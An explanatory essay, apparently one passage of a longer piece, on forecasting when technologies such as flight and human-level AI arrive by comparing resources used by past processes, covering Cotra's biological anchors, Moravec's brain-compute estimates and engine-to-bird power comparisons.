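# Forecasting technology from the resources past processes used

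## Forecasting a date from what a past process used

One way to forecast when a technology will arrive is to find an earlier process that reached a comparable result, estimate how much of some resource it used, and project when people will have that much available. Forecasters have applied this method mostly to artificial intelligence. Since the 1980s, some have estimated how fast the human brain computes and projected when a computer would match it. Others have added up the computation done by the nervous systems of the animals that came before humans. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) combined several such estimates to forecast the arrival of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the industrial revolution.

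These forecasts differ a great deal in their biology and very little in their form. Suppose a past process used an amount R of some resource to reach a result. People today can put an amount A of the same resource into one attempt, and A grows each year by a multiple g. The present process may need more of the resource than the past one did, or less, so the forecast also contains a conversion factor C: the number of units the present process needs for each unit the past process used. The requirement is then C × R, and the forecast date is the year in which A catches up with it. After t years of growth that means A × g^t = C × R, or, solved for t:

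years = log10(C × R / A) / log10(g)

The forecast divides the gap between what people need and what they have, measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), by the number of orders of magnitude they gain each year. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander calls Cotra's forecast "simple division", which is accurate apart from the logarithms. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky puts the same idea in terms of money, with the forecast date being when AI companies can first afford to build a system.

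### A worked example

Let R be 10^30 units, A be 10^24 units and g be 3.16. Since 3.16 is about the square root of ten, two years of growth add one order of magnitude. If the present process is as efficient as the past one (C = 1), the gap is six orders of magnitude and the wait is 12 years. The table shows the wait for other values of C and for faster growth.

| C | Gap in orders of magnitude | Wait if g = 3.16 | Wait if g = 10 |
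|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 3 | 6 years | 3 years |
| 1 | 6 | 12 years | 6 years |
| 1,000 | 9 | 18 years | 9 years |

An error of a given factor in C shifts the date by the same number of years however long the wait is. At g = 3.16, a factor of ten shifts it by two years. An error in g changes the wait proportionally, so it shifts the date more when the wait is longer. Raising g from 3.16 to 10 shortens the shortest wait in the table by three years and the longest by nine.

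This is why people who make such forecasts can seem relaxed about being wrong by a factor of a thousand. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue with past forecasters, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has a fictional version of the roboticist Hans Moravec argue that even an error of three orders of magnitude is just ten years of Moore's law, the long, regular rise in the computing power of chips. That implies a g of about 2, at which each order of magnitude takes a little over three years. The arithmetic is sound, but the defence depends on growth continuing at that pace for as long as the forecast needs, and on the error being three orders of magnitude rather than ten.

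C and R enter the formula only as a product, so forecasters should spend their effort on whichever is less certain. If they know R to within a factor of two but C only to within a factor of a thousand either way, then at g = 3.16 the date could be wrong by six years in either direction. Counting R perfectly would remove only about seven months of uncertainty.

The formula can also give a negative number, which means a date in the past. If C in the example were one ten-millionth, the requirement would be 10^23 units, which people could have afforded two years ago. When the date is in the past, failed attempts are evidence about C. If somebody has used 10^24 units in a serious attempt and failed, C is probably larger than one in a million, or the attempt lacked something other than the resource.

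Real growth rates are seldom constant. In a 2023 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. His best guess for the gap was four orders of magnitude, and a simple model with growth of half an order of magnitude a year (g = 3.16 in the formula above) gave eight years. But that growth rate was an average of a faster start (0.7) and a slower finish (0.4), because at some point the largest training run can no longer take a growing share of the world's AI chips. With the same gap, the estimate rose to about 12 years when Davidson modelled the bottlenecks more carefully, and fell to about five when he let AI systems speed up research and the economy along the way.

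Davidson also thought the gap could plausibly be anywhere from one to eight orders of magnitude, which at half an order a year means two to 16 years. So C can matter a lot. Which error dominates depends on how large each one is. In Cotra's report, Alexander found that the growth rate caused most of the error, while her high and low estimates of the requirement largely cancelled out.

### Base rates and reference classes

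The simplest reason to expect something to take a certain amount of resources is that similar things have taken that much before. A forecast can start from a base rate, which is how often something happened in comparable past cases, or how many resources it took. The reference class is the set of past cases judged similar enough to supply the base rate.

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year of weekly meetings, he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox recalled that about 40% of them had never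 finished, and he could think of none that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. Fox's own estimate had been in line with everyone else's. The book took eight more years, and the ministry never used it.

The team based its own estimate on the details of its plan and its progress so far, which Kahneman calls the inside view. Fox's figures gave the outside view. Kahneman calls the close match between those figures and the outcome a fluke. He argues for the outside view instead on the ground that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies, and the forecaster then adjusts for what is special about the case. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes a formal version for planning projects, in which forecasters move their best guess towards the average of the class and widen their range of uncertainty towards the range of the class.

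Kahneman then asked Fox how the team's skills and resources compared with those of the other teams. "We're below average," Fox replied, "but not by much." His answer is an estimate of C in the formula. The past teams used seven to ten years, and this team would need slightly more than one year for each of theirs. Nobody in the room had reason to think C might be a thousand, because the past teams were also groups of people writing a curriculum.

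Even the textbook's reference class was open to argument, because the book was a curriculum project, a government project and a book with several authors, and each of those classes would have given different figures. The problem is harder for forecasts from natural processes. Human intelligence has evolved once, so a reference class built on it has a single member, and that member is a different kind of process from an engineering project. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, explains that Cotra treats the human brain as a "proof of concept" that some amount of computation is enough to produce general intelligence. On this view, the amount that produced the brain may be informative about the amount a machine would need. Yudkowsky replies that a brain's evolution and a machine's construction are not similar enough for one to supply a base rate for the other.

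### Speeds, totals and the cost of a design

When the resource is computation, it is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Totals are given in FLOP and speeds in FLOP/s, the number of operations performed each second. People write "flops" for both, and confusing them can invalidate a comparison.

GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, by Alexander's account. Joe Carlsmith, in a study for Open Philanthropy, judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. These figures often appear together, but the first is a total and the second is a speed. Dividing the first by the second gives a length of time, 10^8 seconds, and doesn't show that GPT-3 had a hundred million times the computation of a brain. A machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s would take that long, a little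 over three years, to complete GPT-3's training.

The same two units help distinguish the computation needed to run a mind from the computation needed to find its design. The first is measured in operations per second, the speed at which a machine must work to think at a human pace once somebody knows what program it should run. The second is measured in total operations, the number it takes to find that program. For an AI model trained on data, most of that total is training compute, the computation used to produce the model rather than to run it afterwards.

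Karnofsky's account of training explains why designing a model takes so much more computation than running it. Training is a process of trial and error in which the model attempts a task, the training procedure adjusts it slightly, and the cycle repeats, often millions of times. Each attempt requires running the model, so the total computation grows with both the number of attempts and the size of the model. If one attempt took 10^15 FLOP and the model needed 10^12 attempts (both numbers are invented), the design would take at least 10^27 FLOP, although a computer performing 10^15 FLOP/s could run the finished model through one attempt every second.

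R and A must measure the same kind of quantity. If R is the speed of an adult brain, A must be the speed of a computer, and the forecast gives the date when people could run a mind if they already had the design. If R is the total computation of the process that produced the brain, A must be the total computation a project can afford. One of Yudkowsky's characters accuses Moravec of missing this distinction by counting what it takes to run an intelligence and ignoring what it takes to generate one. Cotra separates the two quantities. She measures the computation needed to run a model in FLOP per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much data as a person handles in one second, and uses it as one of several inputs to an estimate of total training compute.

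The amount of resources nature used to design the brain is ambiguous. Epoch AI points out that the brain's "training" could be said to have lasted for a single childhood or for the whole history of animals with neurons. These two readings give values of R that are many orders of magnitude apart.

### Counting better methods once

So far C has been a fixed number, but it falls as people learn more. After a few years of algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods, people may be able to do the same task with far less computation. Yudkowsky describes AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do about everything a human mind can do) as arriving when the rising line of hardware people have crosses the falling line of hardware they need. He grants that the first line is easy to graph but thinks nobody can draw the second.

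Forecasters who do draw it can put the gain in either of two places. They can let C fall each year and keep g for physical computation alone, or they can fix C at its value in some base year and add the gain to g. The second option measures effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress since the base year. In Davidson's example, one FLOP used with 2025 methods may do as much as ten used with 2020 methods. He also notes that the two descriptions are equivalent, since halving the requirement closes the gap as much as doubling the supply.

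Doing both counts better methods twice. In the example with R = 10^30, A = 10^24 and a starting C of 1, suppose physical computation grows by a factor of 3.16 a year while better methods cut the requirement by a factor of 1.78 a year, or a quarter of an order of magnitude. The gap of six orders closes at 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 orders a year, so the wait is eight years. A forecaster who uses a published growth rate for effective compute (here a factor of 5.62 a year, which already includes the better methods) and also lets C fall by a factor of 1.78 a year will close the gap at a full order a year and get six years, which would not look odd. Attaching a date to C helps prevent this error. Cotra does so by asking how much computation a transformative model would need with the methods of 2020, and by counting all later improvement on the other side of the calculation.

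This bookkeeping treats every advance in knowledge as a multiplier on computation, which makes sense only if the old methods would have worked with some amount of computation, however enormous. Davidson states this assumption openly. If the result depends on an idea that no amount of computation could replace, then C in the base year is infinite and the formula gives no date.

### What such a forecast has to establish

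Every forecast of this form needs a sound count of what the past process used and a reason to believe a value for C. The count can be laborious, but researchers can estimate how many operations a piece of nerve tissue performs, or how many animals were alive at a given time, and improve the estimate with better data. C cannot be measured yet, because the present process has not succeeded, so forecasters need another basis for its value. Cotra, for instance, assumed that a transformative model would take about ten times as much computation to run as a human brain. Karnofsky explains this judgment as allowing for the possibility that digital brains are less efficient than biological ones.

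Using a value for C also assumes that the resource is what limits progress. Epoch AI offers some support for this in the case of computation, noting that many of the methods behind modern AI are decades old and became competitive only when researchers could run them on much more hardware. Karnofsky lists what the assumption leaves out, including researchers, experiments, and above all some way of letting a model practise a hard task an enormous number of times. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* applies Cotra's model to predictions from participants in XPT, a forecasting tournament. The model gave earlier dates for transformative AI than the participants gave when they considered everything together. The participants may have expected delays unrelated to computation, or they may not have used this kind of reasoning at all.

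Forecasters have looked at how much energy flight used, how much computation brains and evolution used, and how much research effort went into earlier attempts at the same problem.

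## Flight: comparing engines with birds

Flight is a good first test of these forecasts because the outcome is already known. Birds proved that something heavier than air could fly, and the Wright brothers made the first successful powered flights with a pilot on 17 December 1903. A forecaster in 1890 could have measured how much energy birds use and asked when people would have enough of it. The forecaster could have measured either power, the rate at which a bird's muscles deliver energy per pound of muscle, or the total energy a bird uses to cover a kilometre. Only power would have given a useful forecast, placing the first flights in roughly the right decade.

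### Why the weight of the engine mattered

A fixed wing holds an aircraft up only while it moves through the air, and the air resists that movement, so staying up takes continuous power. The engine supplies the power but also adds weight, and the extra weight needs more power. Suppose each horsepower can hold up s pounds of aircraft, each horsepower of engine weighs w pounds, and a fraction f of the total weight is free for the engine and its fuel. An aircraft of W pounds then needs W / s horsepower, and an engine that strong weighs w × W / s. This has to fit within f × W, so the condition for flight is

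w ≤ f × s

The total weight cancels out, so what matters is the engine's power-to-weight ratio. Fitting a bigger engine of the same kind therefore doesn't help.

The engineer Octave Chanute estimated this limit in the *Conclusion* of *Progress in Flying Machines* (1894). From tests on models, he judged that a fixed-wing machine could hold up about 100 pounds per horsepower and that half its weight could go to the motor and fuel, which set a limit of 50 pounds per horsepower. A flapping-wing machine could hold up as much, but it needed a stronger frame, which left a quarter of the weight for the motor and fuel and lowered the limit to 25 pounds. For a machine lifted by rotating screws, the limit was 15. Chanute warned that rising takes more power than level flight and that his fractions were estimates, so he claimed only that motors of 10 or 15 pounds per horsepower might be enough.

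The table ranks engines and birds by weight per unit of power, from highest to lowest. The figures for birds and for engines up to 1894 come from Chanute.

| Source of power | Pounds per horsepower |
|---|---|
| Lightest electric motors in use, 1890 | 130 |
| Lightest gas engines in use, 1890 | 88 |
| Lightest steam engines in use, 1890 | 60 |
| Bird muscle, ordinary flight | 20 |
| The Wrights' petrol engine, 1903 | 15 |
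| Lawrence Hargrave's steam engine, by 1894 | 10.7 |
| Hiram Maxim's steam engine, by 1894 | 8 |
| Bird muscle, briefly, when rising | 5 to 6 |
| Samuel Langley's petrol engine, 1903 | 2.3 |

The Wright figure comes from the 12 horsepower and 180 pounds given in *1903 Engine*. According to *Wright Engines & Props*, that weight includes water and oil, and the power dropped somewhat as the engine heated up. Museums Victoria gives 140 pounds and a little over 11 horsepower, or about 13 pounds per horsepower.

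People had thought of comparing engines with birds long before 1890. In *Flying*, a May 1853 letter in Scientific American, an anonymous subscriber asked naturalists to measure the ratio of power to weight in birds, and wrote that a machine with a lower ratio "must inevitably fail to sustain itself in the air". This was too strict. The condition above doesn't involve birds, and by Chanute's estimate a fixed-wing aircraft could fly with an engine two and a half times as heavy for its power as the muscle of a cruising bird. Human muscle has roughly a tenth of the power of bird muscle of the same weight, yet the human-powered Gossamer Albatross has crossed the English Channel.

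### Did engines set the date?

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that a single variable, the power-to-weight ratio of engines, forecast flight well. He imagines a late nineteenth-century debate between two characters, Shorty and Longs. Shorty claims that people will build a flying machine within a few years of making motors with a better power-to-weight ratio than bird muscle. Longs objects that nobody understands how birds soar or steer, and that evolution took billions of generations to produce birds.

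Before he had any data, Kokotajlo guessed that flight came shortly after engines matched birds. He then looked up the Wrights' motor and found it close to bird muscle. His research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collected figures for other engines, and the resulting graph showed that engines improved steadily and that flight arrived at about the time they matched birds. Kokotajlo concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but not the decade in which it was invented.

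Kokotajlo lists the gaps in his data. Nanjajjar couldn't find figures for many engines, most of the steam figures are for whole locomotives, and the line for birds comes from one species. Kokotajlo also knew when flight had happened before he chose the variable, so he might have picked it because it fits. The 1853 letter is some reassurance, since its writer chose the same variable without knowing the outcome.

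Chanute's figures support a looser version of the claim. Between 1890 and 1894 the best steam engine went from 60 pounds per horsepower to 8, improving by a factor of about 1.65 a year. At that pace, engines would match a cruising bird in about 1892 and a rising bird in about 1895, so a forecast that flight would arrive when engines matched birds would have been eight to eleven years early. The pace is probably exaggerated, because it comes from comparing engines in ordinary use with two experimental ones. A forecaster in 1890 also couldn't have known it. Still, an error of about a decade is small for a forecast of an unprecedented technology.

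### What engines did not supply

By 1894 Chanute considered steam engines light enough for a start. He ranked balance as the hardest remaining problem and blamed it for almost every failure in practical trials. He also listed steering, taking off and landing safely as problems. In a later account he wrote that it would be premature to add a motor before solving balance. He wanted experimenters to practise first in gliders, with the wind supplying the power, so this work didn't have to wait for a better engine.

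Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, put the engine first, although he had seen the need for balance. In *The Langley Aerodrome* he describes the constant rocking of soaring gulls and buzzards as a sign that flight takes more than strength of wing. But according to the National Air and Space Museum's *Langley Aerodrome A*, he concentrated on the engine and simply scaled up his small unpiloted models, whose aerodynamics, structure and controls did not suit a full-sized aircraft. The engine weighed 120 pounds and produced 52 horsepower, according to a letter from his assistant, Charles Manly, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Langley's Feat—and Folly*. No engine in the world had a better power-to-weight ratio until 1906, according to Google Arts & Culture. Manly nearly drowned in the aircraft's last attempt to fly, on 8 December 1903. Nine days later the Wrights flew with an engine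 that weighed more than six times as much per horsepower.

Kokotajlo can point out that both attempts came in the same month, as one would expect if engines had recently made flight possible. But Maxim had an engine that weighed 8 pounds per horsepower by 1894, and no one made a controlled flight with it. Powered flight needed both a light enough engine and a pilot who could control the aircraft. Parity with birds helped predict only when engines would be light enough, so it suggested roughly the earliest date for flight. The delay after that depended on how hard control turned out to be.

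Kokotajlo answers that control turned out to be "insufficiently difficult" to matter much. He adds that more power makes the remaining problems easier. With engines a hundred times as powerful for their weight, people could have flown some crude craft with a rotor on each side, even without the Wrights' insights. He claims only that more power makes good designs easier to find, not that it makes a bad design work. Langley's design failed despite his engine's sixfold advantage.

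The essay uses flight to make a point about AI, as Moravec had. Many people argue that human-level AI must be far off because the brain is complex, efficient and poorly understood. Kokotajlo replies that the brain would look that way even if a simple design ten times its size worked just as well. A brain that large would have needed ten times the energy and made birth harder, so evolution favoured intricate ways of saving space. Natural selection was already acting on millions of individuals over millions of generations, so finding these refinements took almost no extra resources. A sceptic who points to something the brain has and machines lack therefore also has to show that machines need it and that engineers won't find it soon after they have the necessary computing power.

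Control is an awkward example for this test. Aircraft needed it, and engineers found it about nine years after engines were good enough. Whether that counts as soon depends on what the forecast is for. Kokotajlo himself calls flight weak evidence about AI and asks for a wider study of attempts to build something that nature already had.

### Energy per kilometre

The comparison so far has been of power. In *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020), the research group AI Impacts compared the energy that two animals and nine machines use to travel. It measured distance per unit of energy and mass times distance per unit of energy. The second measure accounts for the weight of the body being moved. The table shows six of the eleven, with ranges where AI Impacts made a high and a low estimate.

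| Flyer | Distance per energy (metres per kilojoule) | Mass × distance per energy (kilogram-metres per joule) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 100,000–600,000 | 0.065–0.36 |
| Wandering albatross | 240 | 1.4–3.0 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm (model aircraft) | 32 | 0.086–0.16 |
| Gossamer Albatross | 2–4.6 | 0.19–0.46 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.08–0.18 | 0.022–0.061 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.0021 | 0.39–0.83 |

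The albatross and the butterfly both flew farther per unit of energy than any of the machines. The butterfly flew 3,000 to 20,000 times as far per unit of energy as the best machine, a model aircraft that crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of fuel. The 747 came last. When the comparison also accounts for mass, the 747 was the best machine, only two to eight times worse than the albatross, and the butterfly fell behind several aircraft.

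Some physics explains why the second measure gives much closer results. In level flight, lift equals weight. The energy a flyer spends is the drag multiplied by the distance, divided by the efficiency with which it turns fuel or food into forward motion. Rearranged, this gives

mass × distance / energy = efficiency × (lift / drag) / 9.8

where 9.8 is the acceleration due to gravity in metres per second squared. Size no longer appears directly, and what remains is two ratios that describe a bird as well as an airliner. *Planes II*, a chapter from the physicist David MacKay's book on sustainable energy, takes the same approach and asks how far a 300-ton 747, a 1 kg godwit and a 100-gram tern can fly. Distance per unit of energy is the same quantity divided by mass, and a 0.6-gram butterfly and a 747 differ in mass by almost nine orders of magnitude. So most of the butterfly's enormous lead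 comes from its being small.

Even the better measure depends on what counts as energy used. The albatross's average of 2.2 would mean that efficiency multiplied by lift over drag is about 22. If its muscles turn a fifth of its food energy into work, its lift would have to be more than 100 times its drag, which is beyond the best gliders. The likely explanation is that albatrosses draw energy from the wind as they soar, and AI Impacts counted only the energy the bird itself spent. *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight* (AI Impacts, 2020) also notes that the bird's speed depends heavily on the wind.

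The ranking changed again in October 2022, when AI Impacts added the Airbus Zephyr S, a 75 kg solar-powered unmanned aircraft, to the comparison. The Zephyr scored 111.7 on mass times distance, well ahead of the albatross, and reduced the butterfly's lead on distance to a factor of about 200. But AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) divides a 26-day flight of 56,000 km by the energy in a single battery charge, although sunlight recharged the battery throughout the flight. By that method, flying for twice as long would double the score. If the aircraft used one full charge each night, its score falls to about 4.3. If it used the same amount of energy again during daylight, the score falls to about 2.1, practically level with the albatross.

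The bird figures are uncertain too. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of monarch butterfly flight* (2020) describes its estimates as very rough, and biologists are still measuring the two ratios in the formula. Macías-Torres (2025), in *Flight energetics in migratory birds*, reports that barn swallows have high aerodynamic efficiency but convert energy poorly, and that another songbird converts it best at intermediate speeds. Any single figure for a bird's energy use therefore depends on the species and its flight speed.

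Better bird data would not have helped a forecaster in 1890, though, because energy in this sense was never scarce. The Wright Flyer went about 0.13 metres per kilojoule, so a kilometre would have taken about 7,700 kilojoules. An albatross covers the same distance on about four. The general formula's conversion factor was therefore about 1,800, but it didn't affect when people first flew, because 7,700 kilojoules is the energy in less than 200 grams of petrol. People could have paid for that much fuel generations before they could fly, so the formula would have given a date long before 1890.

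### Other machines and their natural counterparts

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has made rough comparisons for several cases besides flight. Cotra's report drew on them when it adjusted its estimates from the brain. The table gives his summary figures. "Payback" is the time a system takes to produce or store as much energy as was used to make it.

| Machine and natural counterpart | Measure | Gap in orders of magnitude |
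|---|---|---|
| Solar panel, photosynthesis | Efficiency | Machine 1 better |
| Artificial heart, heart | Energy to run | Machine 1–2 worse |
| V100 graphics chip, brain | FLOP/s per watt | Machine 1–2 worse |
| Machine and animal locomotion | Energy to run | Machine 2 worse |
| Chemical energy storage, liver | Payback | Machine 2 worse |
| Dialysis machine, kidneys | Energy to run | Machine 3 worse |
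| Photodetector, eye | Performance for a given power | Machine 3–4 worse |
| Solar panel, plant | Payback | Machine 4 worse |
| V100 graphics chip, brain | Energy to manufacture | Machine 4 worse |

Christiano found the gaps surprisingly small and consistent. He put the typical machine two to three orders of magnitude behind nature in running efficiency, and a further two to four behind in the cost of making it. But his comparisons range from one order of magnitude better than nature to four worse, a 100,000-fold spread. If the available resource grows by half an order of magnitude a year, this spread shifts a forecast date by ten years. Solar panels alone supply both ends of the range, depending on the measure used, so the choice of measure matters as much as the choice of machine.

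Some of the gaps also rest on guesses. A dialysis machine averages about 170 watts over a week, and Christiano compared this with half a watt for the kidneys, which he guessed from their share of body weight. But weight is a poor guide to energy use, since by his own figures the brain is a small part of the body's weight and uses about a quarter of its energy. His calculation for energy storage gives a gap closer to three orders of magnitude than two. The comparison between a chip and the brain assumes a value for how fast the brain computes, so it isn't independent evidence of how much computation would match a brain.

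Christiano wanted a more representative sample, as Kokotajlo did later. AI Impacts began collecting cases in *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) but listed no results there. Even a good sample would be weaker evidence than Chanute had. The same aerodynamic laws apply to a bird's wing and an artificial one, so before anyone had flown, he could test small models and calculate how light an engine had to be. He could do this without assuming that an aircraft would be as good as a bird, or worse by some typical factor. Christiano, by contrast, could measure the gap between a kidney and a dialysis machine only because engineers had already built the machine.

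## Matching a computer to one human brain

No machine did everything a brain does, so nobody could measure the gap between them as Christiano had for kidneys and dialysis machines. But by the 1980s, robots had programs that did roughly the same work as the retina, one small part of the nervous system. In *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec (1988) used this overlap to estimate that matching the whole brain would take ten trillion (10^13) calculations a second, and he expected machines to equal humans within forty years.

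### From the retina to the brain

The retina, a thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, detects edges and movement before the signal reaches the rest of the brain. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, sets out the arithmetic. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each carrying signals about one patch of the image, and the retina seems to process about ten images a second. Robot vision programs took about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement in similar video. To match the retina, a computer would therefore need

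10^6 patches × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so at the same rate it would need 10^14.

This is ten times the 1988 figure, although the figure for the retina hadn't changed. Moravec had first scaled up by the number of neurons. He explains in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that he switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The 1998 article gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by neurons would multiply the retina's figure by only 1,000 and put the brain at 10^12.

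Anders Sandberg pointed out this mismatch in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), which includes Moravec's replies. Sandberg wrote that the mismatch made Moravec's estimate too small, but Sandberg's own numbers imply that the estimate was too large. He also doubted that the retina is typical, because it is flat and highly optimised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute much more. Moravec replied that evolution can build two small neurons with the same resources as one twice as large, so it should maximise computation per unit of volume, not per neuron. He conceded that the retina might be better or worse than average tissue. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he called the step from retina to brain "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

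Starting from the retina has the advantage of including any computation inside the cells, as long as the retina does nothing important that scientists have missed. When another commentator, Paul Hughes, objected that structures inside each neuron might also compute, Moravec answered that his comparison already covered them because he had compared the output of the whole retina with the output of a program.

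Moravec used computer chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary program needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to a computer running at about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, one-thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth. But he had no independent measure of that efficiency, so a brain estimate of 10^16 instructions per second would have fitted just as well, with an efficiency of about one in 3,000.

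### What Moravec forecast, and for when

| Year of estimate | Operations per second | Method | Hardware forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | Counting switching operations in the brain | A million linked chips, in about ten years, for a few billion dollars |
| 1988 | 10^13 | Retina, scaled by neurons | A $10 million supercomputer before 2010; a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | Retina, scaled by volume | A home computer before 2030 |

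The 1998 forecast follows the general formula. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec puts the personal computers of 1997 at just over 100 million instructions per second, about a millionth of the 10^14 needed to match a human brain. He believed computer power at a given price was doubling every year, which would close the gap in 20 years. At the 1980s rate of doubling every 18 months, closing it would take 30 years.

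In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky has his fictional Moravec forecast human-level AI for about 2010. In *Mind Children*, that is the date when a supercomputer would be fast enough. Moravec recalls in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998) that in the earlier book he had predicted humanlike performance from $10,000 personal computers in forty years, or about 2028. In the new book, he predicted it from $1,000 computers, again in forty years, or about 2038. So Moravec did not expect human-level AI as soon as a single machine was fast enough.

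Moravec's reason was that AI researchers rarely got the best machines. Between 1960 and 1990, general computer power grew by a factor of 100,000, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about a million instructions per second because researchers were buying ever cheaper computers. In the general formula, A was the speed of the computer on a researcher's desk. Moravec expected supercomputers to remain unavailable to them, and asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million machine to develop one artificial human when millions of real ones were available.

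A good answer appears in the same article, where Moravec notes that once a machine has learned something, people can copy the result into any number of other machines. An expensive computer could therefore pay for itself by training a program that millions of people use. For roughly this reason, AI companies have since committed far more than $20 million of computing to single models.

### Counting synapses

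Forecasters who count the brain's parts usually get higher figures than Moravec did. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. The Foresight Institute, a technology think tank, gives upper values of 10,000 connections per neuron and 100 firings a second, which for 100 billion neurons multiply to 10^17. Sandberg counted links between columns of neurons in the cortex and got 10^16.

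Moravec rejected this way of counting in his reply to Sandberg. He argued that computation should be measured by its useful result, because the number of switching events behind that result can vary hugely with the machine's structure. Most neurons also fire far less often than the highest estimates assume.

Joe Carlsmith's 2020 study brought these approaches together and added two more. One of his four methods multiplies the number of signals passing through synapses each second (10^13 to 10^15) by the operations assigned to each signal (one to 100 FLOP), which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Another extends Moravec's approach by using both the retina and artificial neural networks that perform some of the same tasks as the visual cortex.

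His third method starts from the brain's energy use. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, a physical minimum known as Landauer's limit. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If every operation erases at least one bit, that is also the most operations it could perform per second. The fourth method starts from how much information neurons send one another, but Carlsmith considered it too undeveloped to give a firm figure.

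Carlsmith judged that 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s. His judgment assumes the right software, which he said might be very hard to create.

The range from 10^13 to 10^17 covers four orders of magnitude. This changes the forecast date by 13 years if computer power doubles every year, or by 33 years if it doubles every two and a half years.

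### How the hardware forecasts turned out

The supercomputer Moravec forecast arrived early. Moravec notes that several supercomputers had passed 10^13 operations per second by the early 2000s, although Yudkowsky dates this to 2008. Virginia Tech passed that speed by linking 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million, well below the price and well before the date Moravec had forecast. By 2008 the fastest supercomputer ran at about a hundred times that speed.

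The forecasts for cheap computers vary more in accuracy. According to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Kurzweil said in 2001 that a $1,000 computer would reach 2 × 10^16 operations per second in 2023. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4080, a graphics card launched in late 2022 at about $1,200, performs about 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s in standard 32-bit arithmetic. Per $1,000, that is about 500 times less than Kurzweil forecast. With the lower-precision arithmetic common in AI, it is about 100 times less.

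How late this makes Kurzweil depends on the growth rate. He also forecast that a $1,000 computer would improve ten-billionfold in the following 26 years, and at that rate a factor of 500 takes seven years. But Epoch AI found that graphics chips' performance per dollar doubled only about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At this slower rate, a factor of 500 takes 22 years, which moves his date to about 2045.

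Moravec did much better. The same graphics card was already several times faster than the target of 10^13 he set in 1988, at about an eighth of the price he had allowed. It was also within a factor of about two of the target he set in 1998, seven years before the deadline. Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, calls the 1988 forecast "remarkably accurate". However, a graphics card reaches these speeds only on work it can split into many similar calculations, while Moravec measured general-purpose computers. Image processing, the basis of his estimate, does split up this way.

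Moravec succeeded where Kurzweil missed in large part because he set a lower target. If he had used 2 × 10^16 for the brain, his date for home computers would have been wrong too.

### Running a mind and finding one

In 1988, Moravec estimated how fast a computer would have to be to match a human brain. The supercomputers of the early 2000s were that fast, but nobody turned one into a human-level AI. The most direct explanation is that he had estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, not what it would take to find its design.

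GPT-3 gives a sense of the difference. Its 10^23 FLOP of training would have taken a supercomputer performing 10^13 FLOP/s more than 300 years, and the model was still well short of a human mind. Even at Moravec's later figure of 10^14, the training would have taken over 30 years. (Cotra's report also considers the computation a brain performs over a whole lifetime.)

Moravec also considered learning. In his 1998 article, he imagined supercomputers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the computer in each robot, that would process large training sets and then copy the results into the robots. But he didn't say how long they would have to run, so he had no estimate of the total computation.

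In the peer commentary, the economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec whether, if computing power sets the pace of AI, one should fire most researchers and give supercomputers to the rest. Moravec answered with a simple model in which 1,000 researchers with ordinary computers would have enough power for human-level AI in year 20. With the same budget, ten researchers with much larger computers would have it in year 14, but he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. So he did account for the search for a design, which he expected people to carry out through experiments. He thought the search was manageable because evolution had needed at most about 10^18 "survival experiments", including failures, and engineers had already repeated much of that work. He didn't estimate how much computation each experiment would take.

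### Engineers, evolution and spiders

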